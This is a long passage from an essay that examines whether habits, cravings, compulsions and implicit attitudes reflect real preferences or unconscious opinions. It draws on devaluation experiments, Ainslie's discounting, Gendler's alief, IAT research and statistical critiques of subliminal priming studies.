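Some everyday evidence suggests that habits can persist when people no longer want the result. De Wit and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Researchers have found it much harder to create habits in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people with one day's practice cut back. The study had only 31 participants.

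De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 6 or 99 practice trials. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students in both groups largely stopped pressing for that wrist and kept pressing for the other. Extra practice also had no clear effect in a version with loud noises or in a game in which some coins lost their value in a "stock market crash". The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In Amsterdam, the three-day group had pressed the keys more than 11,000 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100 times, yet both groups cut back by a similar amount on the snack they were tired of.

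Two later replications also found no effect of extra training, but most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack, even after a single day. The replicators concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further practice adds little. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money and told 107 students that one of two rewards would now reduce their earnings. About two thirds clearly pressed less for that reward, and the share was higher after three days of training than after one. The students who adjusted least tended to rate the reward as more pleasant. They found a similar link between changes in liking and changes in pressing when they reanalysed the two replications. The correlations in the three datasets were modest,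 from 0.2 to 0.32, so lingering desire probably explains only some of the persistence.

The clearest success with devaluation came from a less artificial setting. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave people a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. On the third or tenth day, players got a message that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. Each visit also had a small cost. People who had played for longer reduced their visits less. The evidence was still uneven, because a score of how far each person adapted averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training.

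People may also have habits that don't show because they usually have time to overrule them. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials and the other for about 40, and then the correct keys for two of the symbols changed. The well-practised group pressed the old keys more often than the other group, but only when they had to answer very quickly.

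Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested whether haste would reveal habits in a devaluation test too. After six days of identical training, one group had to press a different key for some pictures, while another had to stop responding to pictures that led to a devalued outcome. With under half a second to prepare, the first group was right on 89 per cent of the unchanged pictures and 64 per cent of the changed ones, and they gave their old responses much less often when they had longer. In the devaluation group, time made only a small difference. People's memory of which picture led to which outcome also fell from 93 to 79 per cent correct over the training. Someone who has forgotten which outcome an act leads to can't stop doing it when that outcome loses its value, even if they are planning as well as they can.

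We therefore shouldn't assume that the drinker is acting on a stored number. People usually stop an act once they understand that it no longer brings anything they want, and some who continue still want the result. A different finding fits Alexander's cookie better. De Wit and colleagues describe studies in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for M&Ms. A cue they had learned to associate with popcorn drew them towards the popcorn key even after popcorn had lost its appeal. When the same people chose without a cue, they followed their current tastes. The pull depends on the cue rather than the value of the outcome, and doesn't require long practice.

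### Addicts, altruists and anger

Addiction raises a harder problem for Alexander. One commenter asked why addicts find it so difficult to check themselves into rehab if a craving is not a preference. Rehab is the closest thing they have to a green button, so an addict who avoids it seems to be protecting his desire. Another commenter replied that behaviour follows expected reward. Rehab means a long and unpleasant time without the drug, probably with some loss of status, and the benefits come too late to have much influence. If so, an addict can avoid rehab without wanting to keep his craving.

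That is a fair reply about rehab, but the craving still isn't an urge like the one for the cookie. An addict who lies to a doctor to get a prescription, and goes to a second doctor when the first refuses, is pursuing the drug by any means he can find. He would probably press the red button too. A desire can be directed at an outcome even if the person disapproves of it. Alexander himself distinguished wanting, liking and approving of something, and said that a heroin addict likes heroin and wants more of it while wishing he weren't addicted.

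Avowed goals have the opposite weakness. Alexander conceded that conscious preferences often seem cut off from daily life, as when someone believes that helping others matters most but gives away much less than half their income. This person would happily press a button that ended poverty and would refuse to press one that removed their compassion. But pressing a button requires no sacrifice, and the belief has little influence once money is involved. The button test is therefore better at identifying what people endorse than what moves them to act, and a preference in Alexander's sense is supposed to move them to act too.

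One commenter noticed that when he told himself "I want to do X", he often partly meant that he wanted people to see him as someone who does X, or feared being seen as someone who doesn't. Adding a secrecy condition to the buttons could help check for this. If Timmy would no longer press the astronaut button once he learned that nobody would ever find out he had been to space, he may want admiration more than space travel.

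Anger at a missed chance is even weaker evidence. A commenter pointed out that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would not be upset if an exploding star destroyed some of its factories, though its preference would be as strong as any could be. He suggested that anger mainly signals to other people which goals we hold consciously. Others answered that even the paperclip maker might take revenge on a thief, if this deterred further thefts and saved paperclips overall. That would explain why an agent with goals might act angrily towards other agents, but the anger would still depend on who is watching and what they might do next. So Timmy's anger may show only that he thinks somebody wronged him.

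The same desire can also be ego-syntonic or ego-dystonic depending on the circumstances. A commenter said he would never want to act on his desire to punch someone who had outbid him on eBay, but that his desire to read a website about television clichés was unwelcome only when he had a job interview to prepare for. Much of what people call weakness may involve desires like the second, which they would be happy to satisfy at a better time.

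### Compulsions

Alexander had likened his unwanted urges to his compulsions, but compulsions don't fit his distinction well. In the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, one reader defended the idea that people with OCD have an unusually strong preference for certainty. Most people are satisfied if the odds that the door is locked are a hundred to one, while a compulsive checker might need a million to one. Checking would then be a sensible way to reach that unusual level of certainty.

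Others replied that this can't explain someone who must lock the door exactly nine times and is distressed after eleven, since locking it eleven times should make him more certain that it's locked. A reader with OCD described having to touch a red dish on the way out of the back door because of a nagging fear that their mother would otherwise die, even though they knew the dish made no difference. Another said that completing a ritual relieves anxiety, and the relief trains the person to repeat it.

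Alexander's own experience partly supports the certainty account. He would cross his fingers in a peculiar pattern while locking the door, keep them crossed until he reached a notebook, and write down the time. Looking at the note later removed most of his need to check. When he had tried notes without crossing his fingers, he had worried that his memory of locking the door might be false. If his checking were merely a response to a cue, it would not have led him to find a new way to get the same result. A checker like him would press a button that made him sure about the door, but he would also press one that removed the compulsion. The person with the red dish would gain nothing from certainty about the dish, and might only want to lose the fear.

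The laboratory evidence also counts against treating compulsions as unusually strong habits. In earlier experiments, patients with OCD were more likely than other people to keep pressing a pedal to avoid a shock after the experimenters had disconnected the shock. De Wit and colleagues think this reflects weak planning rather than strong habits. In a related task, patients' failures correlated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome, but not with how well they had learned which response belonged to which cue.

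### Wanting to want

Alexander said in 2009 that by "conscious" he meant the things he wants to want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had developed a theory of wanting to want things in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt thinks the most important kind is wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. He compares two addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. If both take the drug, only the unwilling addict can claim that a force other than his own will moved him.

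Alexander's green button tests for second-order desires. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict still desires the drug, and rejecting that desire doesn't make it an aimless force like a tornado. Whether someone endorses a behaviour is therefore separate from whether the behaviour has an aim. A pianist may be delighted that her fingers run through a piece without any thought of a goal, and an addict may pursue a drug with great ingenuity while wishing he didn't want it.

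Frankfurt's theory also does not easily explain why second-order desires should have authority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that they are just more desires, and that being higher-order does not make them represent what the whole person wants. Someone with anorexia may fully endorse her wish not to eat and want her hunger to disappear. She would press Alexander's green button, yet few of us would conclude that she should ignore her hunger.

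The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose work pjeby cited against Alexander, does not rank desires by level at all. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001) he describes a person as a population of interests, each built up around a reward and competing with the others for control of behaviour. An interest in a reward that is close at hand can temporarily beat an interest in a better one that comes later, because people and animals discount delayed rewards along a steep curve:

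V = A / (1 + kD)

*V* is the reward's present value, *A* is its size, *D* is the delay, and *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. Let *k* be 1 per day, and suppose an evening's drinking is worth 6 at the time and a clear head the next day is worth 10. Three days before, the drinking is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the clear head 10/5 = 2, so the drinker sincerely plans to stay sober. On the night, the drinking is worth 6 and the clear head only 10/2 = 5, so he drinks, even though no part of him ever ignores outcomes.

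Ainslie also thought that these interests could bargain without conversation. If the drinker sees tonight as a precedent for the next four nights, including this one, he is choosing between a total value of 12.5 for drinking (6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5) and 12.83 for staying sober (5 + 3.33 + 2.5 + 2). The rule "if I drink tonight, I'll drink every night" can therefore change his choice without changing what he values. Alexander could say that the drinker is managing the temptation rather than making an agreement with it, since nobody has promised anything, but the prospect of future rewards has still influenced the temptation, and it couldn't influence a tornado.

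Using foresight against temptation may not require a reflective self. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons nearly always took a small, immediate food reward instead of a larger, later one. When they could peck a key beforehand to prevent the small reward from being offered, three of the ten learned to do so consistently, though pigeons presumably have no opinion about which of their desires is the real one.

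*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* argues that cached values can produce the same change of mind at the bar without Ainslie's curve. The two explanations imply different remedies. If the drinker is comparing rewards, treating tonight as a precedent gives him a reason to refuse. If the sight of the bar is triggering a cached value, thinking about the next three nights won't change that value, and he would do better to walk home another way.

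## Whether the unconscious holds opinions

A stored value can pull a drinker towards the bar without being an opinion about anything. When Hanson asked what opinions Alexander's unconscious held about their dispute, Alexander expected it to have no more opinions than his kidneys did.

Yet earlier in the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Alexander had written as if the unconscious did have opinions. He reasoned that there are very probably no ghosts, but said his unconscious still makes him flee haunted mansions. It "thinks" fleeing is a good way to avoid danger and is too dumb to see otherwise, so he felt entitled to ignore its opinions. A kidney can fail without being wrong about anything, but if Alexander's unconscious is wrong about whether the house is dangerous, it has at least one opinion.

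Suppose a woman holds the opinion that a bridge is closed. She takes this to be true rather than merely picturing a closed bridge. She can combine it with other beliefs to work out, for instance, that she must leave early. She would normally give it up if she saw cars crossing, and she could tell us about it if we asked. Philosophers disagree about which of these an opinion requires. The haunted house is a hard case because the man who runs seems to meet only some of them.

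### Running from a ghost you don't believe in

Alexander once imagined a bookmaker catching up with him as he ran from the house. The bookmaker offers to go back and look, and to pay Alexander $100 if there is no ghost, but Alexander will owe him $10,000 if there is one. Alexander thought he would accept, betting like a sceptic while he kept running. If *p* is the chance of a ghost, the bet is worth taking when 100(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*, or when *p* is below 1 in 101.

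He also thought he would run even if someone offered him $10 to stay, but would stay for $1 million. It seemed to him that he was calculating with a rather high probability of being killed by a ghost. But if he values his life at $10 million, he should turn down the $10 as long as he puts the chance of death above one in a million, and a sceptic about ghosts can easily be that unsure. He may also simply want more than $10 to put up with being frightened. His price for staying is therefore weak evidence of a hidden belief.

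We also can't infer much about his other beliefs from his fear. Someone who believed a ghost was on the stairs would conclude that people can survive death, and would probably warn the neighbours. The man who runs does neither, and if we ask him whether there is a ghost, he says no.

One reader suggested that the fear is an evolved response to the dark, where there used to be predators, and that people add the story about ghosts afterwards. Alexander partly agreed, but pointed out that he might be at ease in the dark elsewhere and still be terrified in a house said to be haunted. If so, something he has been told changes how a creaking stair affects him. We could test this by having his host tell him that the haunted house is actually the one next door. If his fear then faded, it would have responded to evidence, as opinions do.

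Simpler fears do respond in this way. Cunningham (2017), in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, describes a 1970 experiment in which people learned to expect an electric shock when a bell rang. When the experimenter told them the bell would no longer signal a shock, they still flinched, but much less.

### States that fall short of belief

A mental state can carry information without being an opinion. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used the word "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs. One of his examples is an experiment in which a person sees a pattern of random dots with each eye. The patterns look flat if they are identical, but if the experimenter shifts a block of dots sideways in one of them, the block seems to float in front of or behind the rest. The person's visual system has registered the shift, but the person can't say why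 the block seems to float.

Stich thought that such states differ from beliefs because people cannot become conscious of what they represent, and because they combine with very few beliefs in reasoning. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She will conclude that he is mistaken if she also believes that English has the rule, but not if the rule is only stored in whatever system she uses to produce sentences, even though she follows it when she speaks.

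A study of photographs was a harder case for Stich. Men looked at two almost identical pictures of a young woman and found her more attractive in the one where the experimenter had enlarged her pupils, but they couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so this information was not inaccessible to them in the way a rule of grammar is. Stich replied that the question would create a new belief rather than bring up an old one. Until then, the information would remain isolated from their other beliefs, so a man who noticed that her earlobes were larger too would not conclude that several of her features had grown.

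A state could also have one of the two marks of belief without the other. Declan Smithies, in a blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines that the stored rule does lead the linguist to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although she would not judge that English has the rule if she considered the question. He thinks this would be irrational, because she would be relying on a premise she isn't prepared to accept, and he concludes that the stored rule is still not a belief. For Smithies, believing something means being disposed to judge it consciously when you consider it. On this view, the man running from the house believes only that there are no ghosts.

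In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argued that no state is mental unless it could in principle become conscious. Someone who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. A desire therefore presents its object in a particular way, and Searle thought that only a conscious thought, not behaviour or the firing of nerve cells, could settle which way. On his view, what we call an unconscious belief is the brain's capacity to produce a conscious one, and the stored rules of grammar are not mental.

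An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt Searle's argument. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles. They then labelled the bottles themselves, one as table sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened with sugar from the second. A label reading "safe to consume" would presumably not have put them off, although they knew it meant much the same. Their reaction therefore depended on how the label presented the sugar, and the experimenters could tell this from behaviour. Searle could answer that the participants read the label consciously and felt their reluctance.

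In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) used the same experiment to argue for a new kind of mental state, the alief. An alief combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts sets it off automatically. Her main example is a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but some cling to the side. They aren't trying to deceive anyone, they haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, and they don't feel afterwards that they were lucky to survive. Gendler says they alieve something like "Really high up, long long way down", along with an impulse to get off.

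The philosopher H. H. Price had earlier described superstitions as half-beliefs, which people drop when the stakes rise. A man who usually avoids ladders will walk under one without a qualm if he is about to miss his train. Gendler thinks her cases are different, because she would shudder on a glass bridge even while crossing it to save her child. An alief does not involve accepting anything as true, so if the fear of ghosts is one, Alexander was right that his unconscious has no opinion about them. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, replies that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's examples. A visitor to the walkway might, for instance, hate looking down.

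### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists have studied such conflicts quantitatively in the case of racial prejudice. They call an evaluation an "implicit attitude" when they measure it indirectly, without asking the person for it. The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. As Levy describes it in *Am I a Racist?*, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as possible. In one block of trials, Black faces share a key with negative words such as "ruin", and White faces share the other with positive words such as "puppy". Another block reverses the pairings. Most white Americans are faster when White faces share a key with positive words.

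The usual score, *D*, divides the difference in speed by how much the person's response times vary:

D = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here *M*₁ is the average time when Black faces share a key with positive words, *M*₂ is the average time when they share one with negative words, and *SD* is the standard deviation of all the times in both blocks. If the averages are 800 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 250, *D* is 100/250 = 0.4. By convention, 0.15 indicates a slight preference, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Levy, who rejects racism, reports that his own score shows a moderate bias.

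People's scores are not very stable. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings of the test at 0.50, though scores from different parts of a single sitting agree much better. Someone who scores 0.4 today could easily score 0.2 next month. Most people's opinions about race do not change that fast, so a single score is a poor guide to what someone secretly thinks.

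The test also predicts behaviour only weakly. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of attitude and found an average correlation of 0.27 with people's behaviour and judgements. Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013) looked only at race and ethnicity and found about 0.15. In *A Patchier Picture Still*, Stammers (2017) equates this to about 2.5 per cent of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, but adds that small effects can build up over the lifetime of someone who meets them repeatedly. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports and found that the IAT and direct questions each helped predict behaviour independently of the other, with weights of 0.14 and 0.11. So the test seems to measure something that people leave out when they describe their attitudes.

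It is less clear that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes. Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own Implicit Association Test results for five social groups. On average, each person's predictions correlated with their results at above 0.5. Levy points out that participants may have inferred their attitudes rather than introspected on them, much as someone might conclude that they are jealous after noticing how often they check a partner's phone.

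An opinion also needs definite content, which a reaction time does not provide. Eric Uhlmann and colleagues (2006) taught people to associate an invented group with oppression, and those people then linked the group with negative words on an IAT. A high score could therefore mean that someone thinks a group is bad or that others have treated it badly. An IAT would not answer Hanson either. If Alexander took one that paired the words "conscious" and "unconscious" with good and bad words, we could not tell from his score whether any part of him accepted his argument.

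### Do implicit attitudes listen to reason?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks that implicit attitudes are beliefs, though usually unconscious ones. He relies on experiments in which implicit attitudes change in response to what a message means. Stammers describes one by Pablo Briñol and colleagues (2008), in which people read either a strong or a weak argument for hiring African American professors. The strong argument was based on the candidates' academic merits, and the weak one was that hiring them would be good for the institution's image. Both used the phrase "African American professors" equally often, so an association between words should have changed by the same amount in both groups. But people who read the strong argument then showed less bias on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) than those who read the weak one.

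Levy discusses the finding that people will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but offer less if it has been washed since. If they valued the sweater only because they associated it with good feelings about the celebrity, washing it should not lower their offers, because people feel good about clean clothes too. The buyers apparently infer that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind. But they may have made this inference consciously, so the sweater example is weaker evidence than Briñol's experiment.

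Other results count against Mandelbaum. Aiden Gregg and colleagues (2006) told people about two invented groups, one mostly well behaved and the other mostly badly behaved. The researchers then said they had mixed the groups up. People promptly reversed what they said about the groups, but their implicit attitudes did not reverse. In another study, children watched a video of other children making claims about a Pokémon character that the viewers knew were false. The viewers rejected the claims, but their implicit attitudes shifted anyway. Levy also thinks that the reluctance to drink from the "not poison" bottle comes from a process that ignores the word "not". Such a process would be very bad at reasoning, because it couldn't tell a claim from its denial.

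Levy concludes that implicit attitudes are "patchy endorsements" rather than beliefs or mere associations, because they respond to some evidence and contribute to some inferences, but much less consistently than beliefs do. Lai and colleagues found in 2016 that this responsiveness can also be brief. Nine ways of reducing implicit racial bias worked immediately, but none still had an effect after a delay of between several hours and several days.

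Stammers objects that Levy's category requires a gap between the implicit attitude most responsive to evidence and the belief least responsive to it, and that no such gap exists. Some beliefs that people hold consciously and defend openly respond to evidence less than some implicit attitudes do. Levy himself accepts that we cling to beliefs central to our identity. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* similarly argues that what we say is less sophisticated than philosophers suppose, and that our other behaviour is more sophisticated than they suppose. If we judged opinions only by how well they follow the evidence, many things that people sincerely tell us would not count as opinions.

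Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't think we need a separate mental state to explain the behaviour. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American academic who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, but whose automatic reactions and casual remarks suggest otherwise. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that fully believing something requires living accordingly as well as agreeing with it. On this view, Juliet is somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it. This seems right about Juliet, but it fits the haunted house less well. Alexander would bet against the ghost and run from it, both without hesitating, and calling him "in between" makes him sound vaguely unsure.

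In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson discusses another way to attribute the conflict to the whole person. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs were in fragments, which guided him on different occasions and were never all active at once. The man from the haunted house bets and runs at the same moment, so his fragments can't be guiding him on different occasions. Some philosophers therefore say that a person can believe one thing for one purpose and the opposite for another. This describes the man's behaviour accurately, but doesn't explain why his beliefs differ between purposes when they are about ghosts and not when they are about most other things.

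If Schwitzgebel or Lewis is right, Alexander's unconscious has no opinions of its own, but Alexander is less settled in his opinions than he thinks. Neither Hanson nor Alexander expected that answer to Hanson's question. In *What Do We Want from a Model of Implicit Cognition?*, Holroyd compares the accounts of Gendler, Levy, Mandelbaum, Schwitzgebel and others, and finds them all inadequate. This may be partly because each is meant to explain too many different things. Fear on a glass walkway persists whatever we learn about the glass, while an attitude that shifts when someone gives a good reason for hiring a professor is much more like an opinion.

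### The judge and the two CVs

Cunningham prefers to look for unconscious influences in people's choices rather than in their reaction times. He compares the conscious mind to a blind man and the unconscious to his guide dog. The man feels the dog pull but doesn't know what it has seen. If someone tells him the lights at a crossing are broken, he can't subtract their effect, because he can't tell whether the dog is reacting to the lights or to an oncoming car. So the lights keep influencing him even though he knows they mean nothing.

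He then imagines a judge who consciously wants to treat men and women alike, but has an unconscious preference for men. Extending his example to both ways of matching sex and degree gives four comparisons:

| Candidates | The judge's choice |
|---|---|
| Man with a PhD, woman with a PhD | No preference |
| Man with an MBA, woman with an MBA | No preference |
| Man with a PhD, woman with an MBA | The man |
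| Man with an MBA, woman with a PhD | The man |

Suppose the judge's gut feeling gives a PhD and an MBA 5 points each and adds 1 point for being a man. When both candidates have a PhD, he feels a 1-point pull towards the man, but he disregards it because only sex could explain it. When the man has a PhD and the woman an MBA, the pull is just as strong, but he follows it because he can attribute it to the difference in degrees.

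No single ranking of the four candidates could produce these choices. The man with the PhD beats the woman with the MBA, who ties with the man with the MBA. That man beats the woman with the PhD, who ties with the man with the PhD. The man with the PhD would therefore have to rank above himself. A judge who openly preferred men would choose the man every time, and one who didn't care about sex would not favour whichever degree the man had. The inconsistency suggests that the judge's preference for men does not combine normally with his other views.

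The judge may still be aware of his preference. If he knew that he favoured men and wanted to hide it, he would also wait for a difference in degrees to use as an excuse. Melvin Snyder and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1979, when they let people choose where to watch a film. People were more likely to avoid sitting with someone who wore a leg brace if a different film was showing elsewhere, which gave them another reason for their choice. They may have been hiding their motive from others, from themselves or from both. Making the judge's choices anonymous would reduce his reason to fool others, but he might still want to think well of himself.

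The pattern also doesn't show what the preference consists of. The judge might think that men do the job better, feel more comfortable with them, or simply associate the job with men. Only the first is an opinion. Cunningham cites Stich's linguist as an example of the isolation he is looking for, but Stich used that isolation to show that her stored rule was not a belief. The more isolated the judge's preference is from his other thoughts, the better the evidence that it is unconscious, but the less it resembles an opinion.

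To find an unconscious opinion, we would need a preference that the judge could not detect but that still responded to reasons. We could tell him that women in this job had recently outperformed men, and then repeat the four comparisons. If he stopped favouring the men, but sincerely denied both times that sex had affected his choices, he might have had an unconscious opinion about men and women. He might instead have just started checking his choices more carefully, so we would also test whether unrelated news about the job had the same effect.

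## How to show that a mental process is unconscious

If the judge sincerely denies that sex affected his choices, he may really be unaware that it did. Or he may have had a passing thought about the man and forgotten it, or taken the question as an accusation. Psychologists who don't want to depend on such answers often hide the influence. They show participants a word, number or face so briefly that the participants say they saw nothing, then check whether it affected them.

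These experiments need two measurements. An indirect measure records how the hidden stimulus affects something else, such as how fast people respond to a visible stimulus. An awareness measure tests whether people consciously perceived the hidden stimulus. If there is an effect but no sign of awareness, researchers usually conclude that people processed the stimulus unconsciously.

### The hidden numbers

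Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments of this kind in 1998. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. Participants saw a string of random letters for 71 milliseconds, a number for 43 milliseconds, more random letters, and then a second number that was easy to see. They had to indicate as quickly as possible whether the second number was larger or smaller than 5. They were about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. Psychologists call this effect priming. Participants seemed to have understood the size of a number they could not see.

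To measure awareness, the researchers asked other participants about the hidden number. Six people had to say whether a number was there, and were right 56 per cent of the time. Seven had to distinguish numbers from random strings, and were right 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both tasks. Researchers often prefer such forced guesses to asking people what they saw, because people may be reluctant to say they saw something unless they are sure.

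A percentage can mislead if someone favours one answer, so researchers usually calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Suppose people have to say whether a hidden number is larger than 5. *H* is the share of numbers above 5 that someone calls larger, and *F* is the share of numbers below 5 that they wrongly call larger. The function *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone with an *H* of 0.55 and an *F* of 0.45 has a d′ of *z*(0.55) − *z*(0.45), which is 0.126 − (−0.126), or about 0.25. Someone who says "larger" nine times out of ten, whatever the number, has an *H* and an *F* of 0.9 and a d′ of 0. In another experiment, people who had to tell clearly visible faces from houses had a d′ of 4.5.

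### Weak tests of awareness

Dehaene's participants had a d′ of 0.3 in the first awareness test and 0.2 in the second. Neither differed significantly from zero, so the researchers concluded that people had not consciously perceived the numbers. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the true value is zero, because the test may have been too small to detect a slight ability.

Meyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people, who each made 256 guesses. Their d′ was 0.26, about the same as before, but this time it was clearly above zero. When the researchers kept only the first seven people and their first 112 guesses, to match one of the original tests, d′ was 0.31 but not significantly above zero. The original team had chosen a 43-millisecond display because it was the longest that gave non-significant results. With a larger awareness test, they would probably have had to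 choose a shorter display.

A weak test of awareness makes it easier to claim that a mental process is unconscious, because the test can miss awareness that is there. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, point out that averaging scores across participants can also hide awareness. If everyone perceives the stimulus but half of them mix up the response keys, the group's average score will look like guessing. They developed tests that compare each person's score with what chance would produce. In a reanalysis of 79 published effects, these tests sometimes detected awareness that the usual ones had missed.

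### One ability, two results

Even a good awareness test doesn't show whether the indirect measure contains more information than the test does. Baby boys weigh slightly more than baby girls on average. Someone who guessed a baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55 per cent of the time, but the average weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls would clearly differ. Both results come from the same weights, so a clear average difference on an indirect measure, combined with near-chance guessing, isn't enough to show unconscious knowledge.

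The same thing can happen with hidden numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a volunteer's guesses and reaction times both have a true d′ of 0.2. She guesses right 54 per cent of the time. If her reaction times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, she is 20 milliseconds faster on average when the two numbers match. The last column shows the expected effect divided by its standard error. By convention, this ratio must be about 2 or more for the effect to be significant.

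| Measure | True d′ | Trials | Expected effect | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.2 | 100 | 54 right instead of 50 | 0.8 |
| Reaction times | 0.2 | 100 | 20 ms | 1.0 |
| Guesses | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,080 right instead of 1,000 | 3.6 |
| Reaction times | 0.2 | 2,000 | 20 ms | 4.5 |

A researcher who collects 100 guesses and 2,000 reaction times from a participant will probably conclude that the participant perceives the numbers only unconsciously, even though both measures reflect the same slight ability. Dehaene's team had a similar imbalance, with fewer than 800 guesses in each awareness test and more than 6,000 reaction times.

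To make a fair comparison, Meyen and colleagues converted the reaction times into guesses. They treated every response faster than a person's median as a guess that the two numbers were on the same side of 5, and every slower one as a guess that they were on opposite sides. These guesses had a d′ of 0.25, against 0.26 for the guesses people made deliberately, so the reaction times gave no more information about the hidden number than people could give when asked. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, got a similar result with equal numbers of trials in both tasks. They also varied how bright the hidden number was and how long it appeared, in case Dehaene had missed the conditions that favour unconscious processing. Guesses based on reaction times were no better than deliberate guesses at any level, and were worse when the number was easy to see.

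Meyen and colleagues then estimated both sensitivities for 15 influential studies, which had claimed unconscious processing in 44 comparisons. The indirect measure was significantly more sensitive in eight comparisons, the awareness measure was significantly more sensitive in one, and the other 35 showed no significant difference. They don't deny that real cases exist. One candidate is a 1980 experiment by William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc. They showed people irregular shapes for about a millisecond each, then showed each shape again beside a new one. People picked out the old shape only 48 per cent of the time, but said they liked it better 60 per cent of the time. The percentages are directly comparable because people chose between the same two shapes for both questions.

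### Picking the people who saw nothing

Some researchers try to exclude awareness by dropping the participants who did well on the awareness test. Suppose that everyone guesses right 54 per cent of the time on average, and each person makes 100 guesses. About a quarter of them will be unlucky and get 50 or fewer right, and this group will average about 48. If we tested the same people again, they would average 54, because people chosen for an extreme score tend to be closer to their usual level next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. These people look unaware, but they perceive as much as the people the researchers dropped, so the hidden numbers will still affect their reaction times.

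Five of the 15 studies had this problem, and Meyen and colleagues think it can explain some of the largest advantages they found for indirect measures.

### Hidden grammar

Researchers also argue that if awareness caused the priming, people with better awareness scores should show more of it. If awareness scores and priming are uncorrelated, the researchers conclude that the priming is unconscious. Lucie Berkovitch and Dehaene used this argument in 2019, after five experiments with French words. In one, people said whether a visible word was a noun or a verb. They were slightly faster when a hidden word shown just before it was the same part of speech.

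The argument fails if the scores are mostly noise, because random error weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, estimated these reliabilities by repeatedly splitting each person's trials into random halves and comparing them. Across the five experiments, the highest reliabilities were 0.53 for priming and 0.49 for awareness. At those values, even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.51 (√(0.53 × 0.49)), and most of the reliabilities were lower. After correcting for the noise, they estimated a correlation of 0.39, but the confidence interval ran from −1 to 1. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people who saw more were primed more.

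They also combined the awareness tests from 16 experiments on hidden grammar, with 328 participants. The average d′ was 0.11, small but clearly above zero, although nine of the experiments had found no significant awareness on their own. An experiment would have needed 49 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting awareness of this size, and the largest had 39. The above-zero average shows that some people could tell something about the hidden words, but not that this ability caused the priming. In Berkovitch and Dehaene's data, the average d′ was 0.11 for reaction times and 0.05 for deliberate guesses, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the five experiments do favour unconscious processing on their own. In one, on singular and plural words, d′ was 0.24 for reaction times and 0.06 for guesses. In the other, it was 0.14 for reaction times and −0.23 for guesses, so much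 of the gap comes from people guessing worse than chance.

### Brain scans and hidden differences

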